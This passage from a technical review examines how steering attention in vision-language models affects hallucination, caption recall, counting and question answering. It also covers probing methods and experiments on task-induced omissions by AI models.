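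The captions became more repetitive. Jung and colleagues had another model judge how likely it was that two sentences from the same caption described the same visual content, and the boost raised this likelihood on average. If LLaVA describes the dog in three consecutive sentences, it has fewer sentences left for other objects, such as the cyclist.

These experiments don't establish that static attention causes captions to miss objects, though the link is plausible. Jung and colleagues measured attention on DOCCI and recall on COCO, and they didn't check whether the captions with the most static attention left out the most objects. The boost might also lower recall in other ways, for example by making captions shorter.

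There was a good reason to try boosting attention to the image, though. As LLaVA's caption gets longer, its attention shifts sharply from the image to the text, which may explain why invented details tend to come late in a caption. But *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) found that invented details can arise when a model focuses too heavily on either the text or the image, and proposes balancing the two.

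### Boosting a patch when it becomes relevant

Jung and colleagues designed SPARC to strengthen patches whose attention has just jumped, instead of those with the most attention. For each new token $i$, the method works as follows:

1. It keeps a running average of the attention that each patch $j$ has received: $\tilde a_{i-1,j} = \beta\,\tilde a_{i-2,j} + (1-\beta)\,a_{i-1,j}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average depends mostly on the previous token.
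2. It computes how far the current attention exceeds that average: $r_{i,j} = (a_{i,j} - \tilde a_{i-1,j})/\tilde a_{i-1,j}$.
3. It selects every patch with $r_{i,j}$ above a threshold. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5 is 1.5, so attention has to reach 2.5 times its recent average.
4. It multiplies the selected patches' value vectors by 1.1 in every layer. The model stores these vectors and reuses them for later words, so a patch selected ten times ends up about 2.6 times as strong.

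Suppose a cyclist's patch has been getting 0.2% of the attention and the dog's patch 3%. If the cyclist's patch rises to 0.8% when the caption starts describing the background, its score is 3 and SPARC selects it. The dog's patch still has more attention, but SPARC doesn't select it because its attention hasn't risen.

SPARC also differs from the earlier boost in where it intervenes. Liu and colleagues' method changes scores before the softmax, so raising one patch's attention lowers the attention to others. SPARC changes the value vectors, which the model multiplies by the attention weights after the softmax. Strengthening the dog's patch therefore does not change the cyclist's contribution at that step, although later rescaling can still make that contribution relatively weaker.

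Jung and colleagues tested a version of SPARC that doesn't select particular patches. It multiplies all the image patches by 1.007 at each step, which roughly doubles their strength after 100 tokens. They scored the captions with CLAIR, in which GPT-4o rates how well a caption matches a reference caption of the same image. Unaltered LLaVA scored 56.35, the version without selection 59.10 and full SPARC 61.49. Strengthening all the patches equally therefore achieved more than half of the full improvement. This suggests that PAI's damage may come from how it strengthens the image, and not simply from strengthening all of it.

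CLAIR doesn't measure recall, however, and it may detect omissions poorly. PAI scored half a point higher than unaltered LLaVA on the same images, although it had lost 7 points of recall on COCO.

On COCO, SPARC raised precision by 3 points and recall by half a point. The gain in recall is too small to rely on, since Jung and colleagues don't report the spread across their five samples, but there is no sign of a loss. It is fairer to compare SPARC with PAI at equal precision. Raising SPARC's multiplier from 1.1 to 1.12 brought its precision close to PAI's. Its recall then fell slightly below that of unaltered LLaVA but stayed above PAI's. With LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, SPARC increased recall and left precision about the same.

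Human evaluation gave similar results. Annotators compared captions of 100 detailed images and chose the better one for precision and for recall. They preferred SPARC to unaltered LLaVA on both. SPARC did better than the plain attention boost on recall and slightly worse on precision.

SPARC is still safe only within a limited range of settings. CLAIR scores peaked at a multiplier of 1.1 and had dropped to 57.93 by 1.15. Lowering the selection threshold to 0.5 reduced the score to 52.03, well below unaltered LLaVA. A lower threshold makes patch selection less strict, but it also amplifies the image more overall because more patches are selected. Either change could explain the lower score.

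### Treating the background as noise

Zhang and colleagues' Prefill-Time Intervention is closer to feature steering because it adds a fixed direction to the model's internal vectors. To find the direction, they made two versions of each of 100 COCO pictures, one showing only the target object and one showing only the background. They ran both through the VLM, subtracted the background's vectors from the object's, and averaged the differences over patches and pictures.

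The method steers once, after the model has processed the image and the question but before it generates any of the answer. By then the model has stored a key and a value for every image patch, which it uses to generate each word. Zhang and colleagues add one "object minus background" direction to all the image keys and another to all the values. They make a similar adjustment to the last text token, using directions that contrast a caption's object words with its other words.

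Steering counted as a success when it moved attention from the background to the object. The measure was the share of each attention head's attention to the image that fell on the object's patches, compared before and after steering. Any increase in the object's share therefore reduces the share left for the rest of the image. If the target is the dog and the mask covers only the dog, the cyclist counts as background, and the measure improves when attention moves from the cyclist to the dog.

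Like a feature set to one strength on every patch, the key direction adds the same amount to every image patch's score. This raises the image's share of attention relative to the text but doesn't change the patches' shares relative to each other, so it isn't obvious how it would favour the object. The shift towards objects that Zhang and colleagues observed in many heads must come from something else, such as the normalisation that follows the addition or changes in the queries as the steered values take effect.

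The method greatly reduced inventions. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions containing one fell from 47.4% to 15.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't report recall, but they do report F1, without defining it for captions. If it is the usual harmonic mean, we can recover recall $R$ from F1 ($F$) and precision ($P$, which is $1 - \mathrm{CHAIR}_i$):

$$R = \frac{F\,P}{2P - F}$$

| What Zhang and colleagues steered | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ | F1 | Recall implied |
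|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7% | 75.3 | 66.8% |
| Text, last token only | 12.0% | 76.5 | 67.7% |
| Image, last token only | 12.4% | 76.4 | 67.7% |
| Image, all tokens | 6.2% | 70.3 | 56.2% |
| Full method (image, all tokens; text, last token) | 5.4% | 72.7 | 59.0% |

On this reading, the full method lowered recall by about 8 points, and steering the image alone lowered it by more than 10. The size of the drop is uncertain because the implied recall of unaltered LLaVA is well below the 79.46% that Jung and colleagues measured, so the two groups may have calculated their scores differently. The direction is more certain, because recall must fall if precision rises and F1 falls.

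In the table, the loss also seems to depend on how much of the image the researchers steer. Changing a single token position slightly reduced the number of invented objects without lowering recall. Adding the object direction at every image position removed most of the invented objects and apparently many real ones too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that overemphasising the image biases the model towards fine details and lowers the quality of its text. They also found that captions became much shorter when they set both the key and value strengths to their highest levels, so some objects may have disappeared because the model stopped writing sooner.

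In one printed example, unaltered LLaVA describes a grey cat on a desk with a keyboard, several books, a television and a refrigerator. After Prefill-Time Intervention, the caption mentions only the cat and the desk, and otherwise describes the cat's size, fur, gaze and position. In another example, DeepSeek-VL-Chat's caption for a picture of a white bird on someone's hand mentions a whiteboard with drawings. The whiteboard still appears in the captions produced with two other steering methods, but not in the one produced with Prefill-Time Intervention.

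Some of the missing items were presumably inventions, which the method is meant to remove, and the refrigerator was probably one of them. But these captions also emphasise the main subject in a way the unaltered ones don't. Three of the six that Zhang and colleagues print state that the person or animal is the focus of the image. The examples are few and were chosen to show fewer inventions, so we can't tell from them how often real objects are left out. Counting the labelled objects missing from each caption would measure this, and COCO already provides the labels.

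### Intervening only on uncertain words

Lei and colleagues tried to limit side effects by leaving most of the caption alone. Their method, Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI), assumes that a model is most likely to invent details when it is unsure what to write. At each deep layer, CAI converts the model's current state into probabilities for the next word and calculates their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, CAI boosts attention to the image in the next layer. On a set of yes/no questions, it intervened on between 7% and 39% of tokens, depending on the layer.

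The boost resembles Liu and colleagues' but has a separate strength for each patch:

$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + |A_j|\,w_j, \qquad w_j = \sigma\big(\cos(h, v_j)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the current token's vector at the lowest layer, $v_j$ is the vector of patch $j$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The aim is to strengthen the woman's patches when the word is "woman" and the motorcycle's patches when the word is "motorcycle".

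The weights favor relevant patches only moderately. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $w_j$ can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and a patch unrelated to the word, with a cosine of 0, still gets 0.5. Every patch gets a substantial boost whenever the method acts, so most of the method's selectivity must come from when it acts and in which layers, rather than from how it weights the patches.

Even so, CAI was much better than the uniform boost at preventing inventions. Without contrastive decoding, CAI reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with an invention from 56.6% to 43.6%, while the uniform boost reduced it only to 54.8%. With contrastive decoding, the share under CAI was 39.6%. CAI also reduced the share on Qwen3.5-4B, a much newer model, from 36.2% to 29.8%.

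Lei and colleagues don't report caption recall, so we can't tell from these results whether the captions left out more real objects. They prove that a small boost changes attention only slightly, but only for a simplified rule that multiplies attention weights by $e^{\lambda s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the patch's similarity to the word. In the rule they use in practice, the boost also depends on the existing score. With $w_j = 0.5$, a score of 4 becomes 6, which multiplies that patch's weight before normalisation by about 7.

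Changing one word can also alter the rest of the caption. If the model is unsure whether to continue with "dog" or "cyclist", a boost that favours "dog" may lead to another sentence about the dog. The boost might instead favour "cyclist" if the cyclist's patches have high scores at that moment. It is an open question which happens more often, and measuring recall would help answer it.

The entropy check also can't catch every omission, because the method acts only when the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. If LLaVA describes the dog and then ends its caption with high confidence, nothing triggers the boost, and the caption omits the cyclist.

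## Does directing attention help or hurt on counting and questions about crowded scenes?

Directing attention often helps a model answer questions about whatever it was directed to, but it can seriously hurt accuracy if the model loses something it needs. In one test, doubling attention to the picture raised a model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. The same doubling cut a closely related model's accuracy at counting shapes from 33% to 7%. These experiments steer attention weights, not SAE features. Questions are easier to score than captions because each has a definite right answer, but that answer usually concerns only part of the picture.

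### Counting shapes on patterned backgrounds

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, generated 50 pictures, each with up to 50 non-overlapping black circles on a white background. They changed one property at a time, such as the colour of the shapes or the pattern behind them, without moving the shapes. Without steering, the models did worse as the number of objects grew. On plain coloured backgrounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was off by 4% on average with fewer than ten objects and by 45% with 40 to 50.

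For the steering experiments, the researchers used patterned backgrounds and three VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its successor Qwen3-VL-8B, and Kimi-VL-A3B. They multiplied the attention weights after the softmax and rescaled them to sum to one again. The main strategies were:

- doubling or halving the weight of every image patch
- reducing the weight of everything except the image patches to almost zero
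- doubling the weight of patches that contain an object, with or without halving the weight of the other patches

The last strategy needs to know where the objects are, so a separate model outlined them first. A patch counted as containing an object if the object covered more than a tenth of it. Sengupta and colleagues applied the strategies in all layers or only in the early, middle or late ones. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-VL, where only an exact count was correct:

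| Steering | Under 10 objects | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–39 | 40–50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 0% | 19% |
| Objects doubled, early layers | 61% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 20% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, early layers | 57% | 11% | 15% | 12% | 1% | 19% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, late layers | 61% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 1% | 19% |
| Whole image doubled, all layers | 52% | 7% | 5% | 22% | 10% | 19% |
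| Whole image halved, all layers | 54% | 2% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Text almost cut off, early layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 18 strategies tried on this model, 14 scored within a percentage point of the unsteered mean. Three scored zero, and all three removed nearly all attention to text, either in the early layers or throughout. The text includes the question, so we can't tell from these failures whether the model needs the background of the picture. One of the three strategies restored the text's normal share of attention after the first 12 layers, but the model still got nothing right, so steering a few layers can be enough to ruin the answer.

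Large changes in opposite directions can also leave the mean unchanged. Doubling attention to the whole image halved accuracy for 10 to 19 objects and more than doubled it for 30 to 39. That could happen if the boost made the model answer with larger numbers, which would help only where it had been counting too low. Sengupta and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so we can't check this.

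### Is the background disposable?

The strategies that double the objects' weight come in pairs, with and without background suppression, so we can see what suppression adds. Sengupta and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL on photographs from FSC-147, a collection made for counting. The mean accuracies were:

| Model and images | Layers steered | No steering | Objects doubled | Objects doubled, background halved |
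|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, shapes | Early | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, shapes | Middle | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, shapes | Late | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL, shapes | Early | 33% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL, shapes | Middle | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL, shapes | Late | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL, photographs | Early | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL, photographs | Middle | 22% | 22% | 12% |
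| Qwen3-VL, photographs | Late | 22% | 20% | 26% |

Suppressing the background changed accuracy on the shapes by at most two points, even though this should be the easiest case for ignoring the background. The striped or dotted patterns contain nothing relevant to the question. All the patterned pictures reuse the same 50 arrangements of objects, so a two-point difference is weak evidence either way.

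On the photographs, which have real backgrounds, suppression seemed to hurt in the middle layers and help in the late ones. But the published percentages fit a test of only about 50 photographs. For example, 20.4% is 10 correct out of 49. The fall from 22% to 12% would then be about five photographs, and the rise from 20% to 26% about three.

We can't tell from Kimi-VL's results whether directing attention helps or hurts, because the background suppression may not have taken effect in those runs. Accuracy is the same to the last digit with and without suppression, in all three groups of layers and on both kinds of image, although halving the weight of most patches should change at least one answer.

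Suppressing the other patches takes much more attention away from the rest of the picture than amplifying the target alone. Suppose that at some step the image gets 20% of the attention, the text gets 80%, and the target holds 12% of the image's share. Doubling only the target's weight leaves every other patch with 98% of its old weight, because most of the attention the target gains comes from the text. If we also halve the weights of the other patches, they keep only 53%.

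Giving objects more attention can make even the count of those objects less accurate. In Qwen3-VL's middle layers, doubling the weight of the shapes cut counting accuracy from 33% to 11%, with no background suppression. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that boosting objects in early and late layers is the most robust strategy. Qwen3-VL's results agree in direction, but the gains are small.

The steering tests excluded one patterned background, bubbles, which all the models counted as objects. Yet of all the backgrounds, bubbles were the most like clutter. Suppressing them might have improved the count of the intended shapes, and asking the steered model to count the bubbles could then have shown how many it still detected.

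### Raising attention where the answer is

Fan, Luo and colleagues found in *Tinted Frames* (2026) that the wording of a question can redirect a model's attention. They rewrote each question in open, yes/no and multiple-choice forms that required the same information from the picture. About 10,000 questions came from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, and 300 from V*, which covers small details in high-resolution pictures. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed 19% of its attention to the region with the answer for open questions, 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V*, the share roughly halved.

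The model's answers changed too. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again in other forms, such as yes/no. Qwen2.5-VL lost up to 26% of its correct answers on GQA. On another benchmark, questions about counting and object positions were among the worst affected. This test can only detect losses, because it leaves out questions the model got wrong in open-ended form but might have got right as yes/no questions.

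To find out whether the shift in attention caused errors, Fan and colleagues steered it back towards its open-question level. They either raised attention to the whole image, or raised it only inside a hand-labelled box around the relevant region while keeping the image's total constant. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Steering | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
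|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image raised | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| Box raised, image total constant | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 | about +1.3 |

Each V* gain amounts to five to nine questions. The GQA gains are smaller but were measured on far more questions, and only the box produced a clear improvement there. These results are good evidence that directing attention to the right place helps with the question asked.

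The image's total attention is constant, so any attention the box gains comes from the rest of the picture. If the GQA figures are shares of image attention, the box's rise from 12% to 19% cuts the share left for the other patches from 88% to 81%, so they keep about 92% of their old share on average. For a cyclist outside the box, a 5% share would typically fall slightly, to about 4.6%.

That loss may or may not change an answer about the cyclist. Fan and colleagues tested steering on the question that each box belongs to, so their results don't measure what the model could still report about the rest of the picture.

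Some questions also need information from outside the box. One of Fan and colleagues' examples asks what the person near the garbage bin is wearing. If the box covers only the person, steering takes attention away from the bin, which the model needs to identify the right person. The average gain on GQA suggests that this loss doesn't often outweigh the benefit, but a separate score for such questions would show whether they gained less.

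Labelling a box by hand also requires knowing where the answer is, so Fan and colleagues trained eight extra input vectors that make attention under yes/no and multiple-choice questions resemble attention under open ones. With these vectors, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.5% on V* but fell from 71.5% to 68.8% on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions. GLM-4.1V's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.8% on V* but fell from 88.5% to 87.2% on POPE, the object-presence test. Improving attention for one kind of question can therefore come with lower accuracy on another, although these benchmarks use different pictures and so don't measure context loss within a scene.

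### When the model has stopped using the picture

Attention to the image can also fade while a model reasons. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning VLMs at different points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose with more reasoning at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. In one example they plotted, attention to the image shrank to almost nothing as the reasoning went on.

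Vision-R1, one of these models, misread the picture in 55% of its errors and made a logical mistake in 33%. In most of the cases where it misread the picture, it had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. Tian and colleagues call this a loose measure, since one lucky answer at any stopping point is enough to count. Better evidence is that final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when the model was shown the image again four times during its reasoning.

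Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, created a more extreme version of the problem. After a model had begun reasoning about a picture, they replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying it would check the figure again. In one counting problem, they replaced a purple cube with a cyan one, and the model kept counting the purple cube.

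They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an Instruct version and a Thinking version trained to reason at length, on 800 pairs of pictures. In the third column, they doubled attention to all the image patches, in every layer, while the model wrote the rest of its answer:

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | After the swap | After the swap, image attention doubled | After the swap, user asks for a re-check |
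|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 54.8% | 67.5% |

The Thinking version gained 18.2 percentage points, a little under half of what it had lost. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that too little attention to the image causes the failure. The gain shows that more attention helps, but a plain request from the user helped more, so low attention is probably not the whole explanation.

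Doubling the attention on every image patch leaves the patches' relative shares unchanged, so this boost doesn't favour a dog over a cyclist. The extra attention is taken from the text, which in this test includes long reasoning about a picture that is no longer there.

### Why the same boost can help and hurt

Doubling image attention in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy from 46.6% to 54.5% on the picture-swap test but lowered it from 33% to 7% on the shape-counting test. One difference is that much of the text was misleading after the picture was swapped, so attending to it less was useful. The text in the counting test was mainly the question itself, with no outdated description to ignore.

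This may not be the full explanation, because the two groups also used different tasks and Shi and colleagues started steering only after the swap. The same doubling left the accuracy of Sengupta and colleagues' Qwen3-VL almost unchanged on the FSC-147 photographs (22% before and 23% after), so doubling doesn't always cause the collapse seen on shapes.

Still, these results are compatible, because the effect depends on what loses attention and whether the model needs it to answer the question. Accuracy improved when Fan and colleagues moved attention from the rest of the picture to the region with the answer. It fell to zero under Sengupta and colleagues' three failed strategies, which took attention away from the question. A caption has to cover the whole picture, so boosting attention to patches that already stand out can lower the caption's recall, even if the same boost helps with a question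 about one of those patches.

Tian and colleagues' remedy was to retrain a model with a reward for correctly judging short claims about the picture at random points in its reasoning, without specifying where it should attend. Adding this reward at its best weight raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 49.0% to 52.5%. The reward depends on correct judgements, so extra attention to the image increases it only if that attention helps the model see what is there. This is training rather than steering, but it suggests that attention is useful as a way to read the picture and is a poor goal in itself.

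### Two questions about one street

Suppose we raise attention to the dog in our street scene and ask, "What colour is the dog's collar?" The model got this wrong before the steering but now answers correctly. We then start again with the original picture, keep the steering on the dog, and ask, "What colour is the cyclist's helmet?" We can't tell from the first answer whether the second will be right.

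The steering must stay on the dog for both questions. If we moved the box to the cyclist for the second question, as Fan and colleagues' method would, a correct answer would show that steering can follow the question, but not that the model keeps information about the cyclist when steered toward the dog.

With 100 such scenes and two steering methods, the invented results might look like this:

| Steering on the dog | Collar correct | Helmet correct | Context loss on this question |
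|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | – |
| Method A | 80 | 59 | 1 point |
| Method B | 80 | 30 | 30 points |

If a study tested only the collar question, the two methods would score equally, with a gain of 20 points each. Averaging the scores on the two questions can also hide a loss. A method that got 95 collars and 30 helmets right would raise the average from 60% to 62.5% while halving the number of correct answers about the cyclist.

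A single question about a helmet tests only a small part of the rest of the street. Tian and colleagues' training claims could provide many more tests. For each picture, GPT-5 wrote ten true and ten false claims without seeing the question the model had to answer, so many of them concern things that are irrelevant to the question. The claims about a photograph of a bus on a trailer, for example, mention the clouds in the sky and the number on the back of the bus. A researcher could steer the model towards the dog and count how many such claims about the rest of the street it still judges correctly.

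## Is overlooked content missing from the model or only from its answer?

When an instruction makes a model overlook something, the content is often missing only from the answer. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, pasted a yellow star onto chest images and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, count the ribs. In 22 usable comparisons, GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but it reported the star in 21 of them when asked to describe everything. Steering could remove content from the model itself, because it can change the vectors that hold the picture's content. A steering study therefore needs to test whether the model has lost an object, such as a cyclist, or just doesn't mention it.

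### Three explanations for a missing cyclist

Suppose we raise the dog feature and the caption leaves out the cyclist. The model may never have encoded the cyclist, perhaps because it is small and blurred. Steering may have weakened information that was there before. Or the steered model may still have the information and write about something else. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Explanation | Unsteered model, asked to list everything | Probe before steering | Probe after steering | Steered model, asked about the cyclist |
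|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | No cyclist | Fails | Fails | "No" |
| Weakened by steering | Cyclist | Succeeds | Does worse | "No" |
| Available but not mentioned | Cyclist | Succeeds | Succeeds | "Yes" |

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect the cyclist from the model's internal vectors.

Real results may not fit these rows neatly, because even the unsteered model might fail to report a cyclist that the probe finds. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier study by Fu and colleagues in which direct readouts from the image encoder did better on visual tasks than the answers of the VLMs built on it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) also cites research suggesting that some perceptual failures start in the language model, even when the encoder's vectors are adequate. The unsteered model's failure to mention the cyclist therefore doesn't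 show that the cyclist was never encoded.

Asking the steered model directly is the easiest of these tests, but a single yes/no question doesn't rule out a general tendency to say yes. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version to test whether VLMs recognised things such as plants and landmarks. They asked separate yes/no questions about the true name and three wrong names of the same kind. The model passed only if it said yes to the true name and no to the others. A model that guesses at random passes one time in 16, and a model that always says yes never passes. For the street scene, the wrong names could be "motorcyclist", "skateboarder" and "horse rider".

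A steered model that answers no to every question would fail this test even if it still had information about the cyclist. Asking about another visible object that steering is unlikely to have affected helps detect this. Vo and colleagues warn that the labels from their own tests describe a model's behavior and don't establish the cause of an error.

### What a probe can prove

To build a probe for cyclists, a researcher takes patch vectors $x$ from many street photographs and finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when a cyclist is present. Training the probe doesn't change the vision model. After steering, the researcher can apply the same probe to the new vectors or train a new one on them, and the two probes can give different results.

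The SAE procedure that adds back the reconstruction error moves a vector only along the dog direction $d_k$, so any probe whose weights are at right angles to $d_k$ gives exactly the same score as before. In a CLIP vector of 768 numbers, a fresh probe can still use the other 767 dimensions, so at the steered layer it will probably find the cyclist about as well as before, however strong the steering is.

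A useful test has to probe later layers, after attention and normalisation have acted on the change. Even there, a fresh probe may overstate what the model can use. If steering shrinks the cyclist's signal to a tenth of its size without burying it under other variation, a fresh probe can compensate with weights ten times as large, but the model's later layers can't because their weights are fixed. The old probe is a better guide to what those layers can use, since both learned from ordinary vectors. If the old probe fails and the fresh one succeeds, the information is still there but may no longer be in a form that the model can use.

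A probe's success can also be misleading. Late patch vectors contain information from all over the picture, so a probe may learn that bicycle lanes usually come with cyclists. A model can infer things it hasn't seen. Huang and Wang asked a VLM about a skateboarding move called a grind, but gave it a blank image and no sentence naming the move. When they read the model's internal state, "grind" still ranked ninth among all the words in its vocabulary. A probe for cyclists therefore needs to be tested on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the cyclist is there.

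A failed reading is even harder to interpret, because the reading method may be at fault. In one comparison, Huang and Wang averaged the vectors at the image positions in the language model and looked for the name of the main object. The name was among the ten highest-ranked words for only 0.8% of 128 images. The figure rose to 69.5% when they first subtracted the average vector of a set of ordinary photographs. The images and the layer were the same both times, so the first result would have been very poor evidence that the objects were missing.

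### Readable but not reported

Huang and Wang read concepts without training a classifier for each object. For each layer, they estimated a matrix $J$ that describes how small changes in a vector there affect the language model's final vector, on average. The score of a word is then

$$u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(Jh)$$

where $h$ is the internal vector, Norm is the model's final normalisation and $u_w$ is the output vector for word $w$. If "bicycle" ranks near the top, they call the concept readable at that point.

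They used this method on Qwen3-VL-8B with 100 COCO scenes. For each scene they chose three visible objects and wrote three questions, each pointing to one object by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. Just before the model answered, they checked whether the object the question pointed to ranked above the other two. In the early layers, this almost never happened for all three questions about a scene. It happened much more often in later layers, but the increase was much smaller when a grey image replaced the photograph. The question therefore affects which objects are easiest to read inside the model, as well as which one appears in the answer.

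This score compares only the order of the three objects. The two that the question didn't ask about might rank second and third or in the thousands, so the score doesn't measure how often unreported objects remain readable. Individual examples show that they can. One picture has a dog in the foreground and a distant cat beside a tree. A neutral question made "dog" the most readable of the three, and the model answered "dog". A question about what was in the distance made both "cat" and "tree" readable, "tree" in earlier layers than "cat", but the model answered only "cat".

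Another picture shows a cup and a book. The model answered "cup" both when asked directly and when told to ignore the book and name the other object. That instruction made "book" much less readable from the model's internal state just before the answer. In this example, the instruction changed the internal state without changing the answer.

### Changing a concept to see whether the model uses it

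To find out whether the model uses what they could read, Huang and Wang intervened on the language model's internal vectors. They did not use SAE features or change the image encoder. They represented each concept by a set of word directions and swapped the part of the vector that lies along those directions:

$$h' = (I-P)\,h_{\text{source}} + P\,h_{\text{target}}$$

Here $P$ picks out the part along the chosen directions and $I-P$ keeps the rest. In one example, researchers showed the model a Canadian flag but replaced the country-related part with the one from an Australian flag. When they asked for the country's capital, the model answered "Canberra" instead of "Ottawa". It evidently used the country information to work out the capital.

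The result depended on which directions were used. Across pairs of national flags, five directions per country, chosen to reconstruct the model's internal vector, changed nearly every answer about the capital to the intended one, while about eight directions based on forms of the country's name changed fewer than half. A direction for the word "cyclist" might likewise capture only part of how a model represents the cyclist.

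They also removed and restored the country-related part, again with the capital question. They removed it by replacing it with the corresponding part from a run with a grey image, and restored it by copying it from the flag run into the grey run. With up to 35 directions per country, restoring it brought back the correct capital in about 85% of cases. But only 15% of all cases both regained the answer when the part was restored and lost it when the part was removed. In the other 70%, the selected part was enough to produce the answer but was not necessary, presumably because other parts of the vector carried the same information.

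If the "cyclist" reading drops after steering, the model may therefore still be able to report the cyclist through another pathway. These experiments used simple pictures of flags and didn't test whether strengthening one object hides another, so they help explain what internal readings mean but don't show whether steering causes context loss.

### Counting passes, missing the gorilla

People also fail to report obvious things when a task occupies them. Simons and Chabris (1999) had people watch a video and count the passes made by one basketball team. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it can affect experts too. Shin cites a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla added to a chest scan, although many had looked directly at it.

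Shin tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models, starting with text. Each of 64 invented radiology reports described a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. Four models received the reports with three different instructions. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the second finding:

| Model | Report all significant findings | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule |
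|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column mostly show that the models followed the instruction, which forbade them to mention anything else. The nodule work-up is a better comparison for steering because it calls for detail about one thing without forbidding mention of others.

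The figures for the OpenAI models are probably a little too low, because the two language models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the OpenAI models still mentioned the second finding in only 19% to 20% of cases.

For the image test, Shin added a star or a translucent disc to 12 images, on the left or the right, which gave 48 pictures. The same four models received each picture with two instructions. One was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the other was to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. An omission counted as task-induced only if the model reported the object in that same picture when asked openly. This rule excludes objects that the model couldn't recognise in the first place. The results for the star, partly reconstructed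 from the published rates and significance tests, were:

| Model | Reported the star when asked openly | Of these, omitted it while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 of 22 | 21 (100%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 of 22 | 17 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 24 | 8 (38%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 24 | 7 (37%) |

Without the rule, the Claude models would appear to have omitted the star 46% and 50% of the time. In a steering study without it, steering would likewise appear to have caused the omission of cyclists that the model never recognised.

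The open instruction may make the models look more perceptive than they are, because it suggests that there may be something artificial to find. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none, so some of its correct reports could have been guesses. It still reported one much more often when there was one (86%), which gives a $d'$ of 1.38. The image set was also small and flawed, with two duplicated scenes, an anatomical illustration and a photograph of X-ray equipment. On the eight distinct chest X-rays alone, GPT-4o reported the star 94% of the time when asked openly and never while counting.

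Three more capable models gave very different results on a subset of the text reports. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the second finding in 83% to 96% of answers under narrow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9%, and GPT-5 never did, although Shin excluded many of GPT-5's answers because they were empty. A narrow instruction evidently doesn't force a capable model to leave things out. None of the three was given the image test, so these results may not hold for images.

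Answer length explains some of the omissions. With one narrow question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the second finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku mentioned it 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still left it out. A steering study should record caption length because it may also affect what captions omit.

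Shin also tried a remedy in which Claude Sonnet received GPT-4o mini's report with the original description and had to flag any critical finding missing from the report. In 24 cases with a second finding, this raised the share in which that finding was mentioned from 0% to 100%. In 24 cases without one, it produced three false alarms, but none involved an invented acute condition. This check can catch an omission but can't explain why it happened, because the second model reads the original itself. Likewise, an unsteered model could find the cyclist even if steering had erased it from the first model.

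### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

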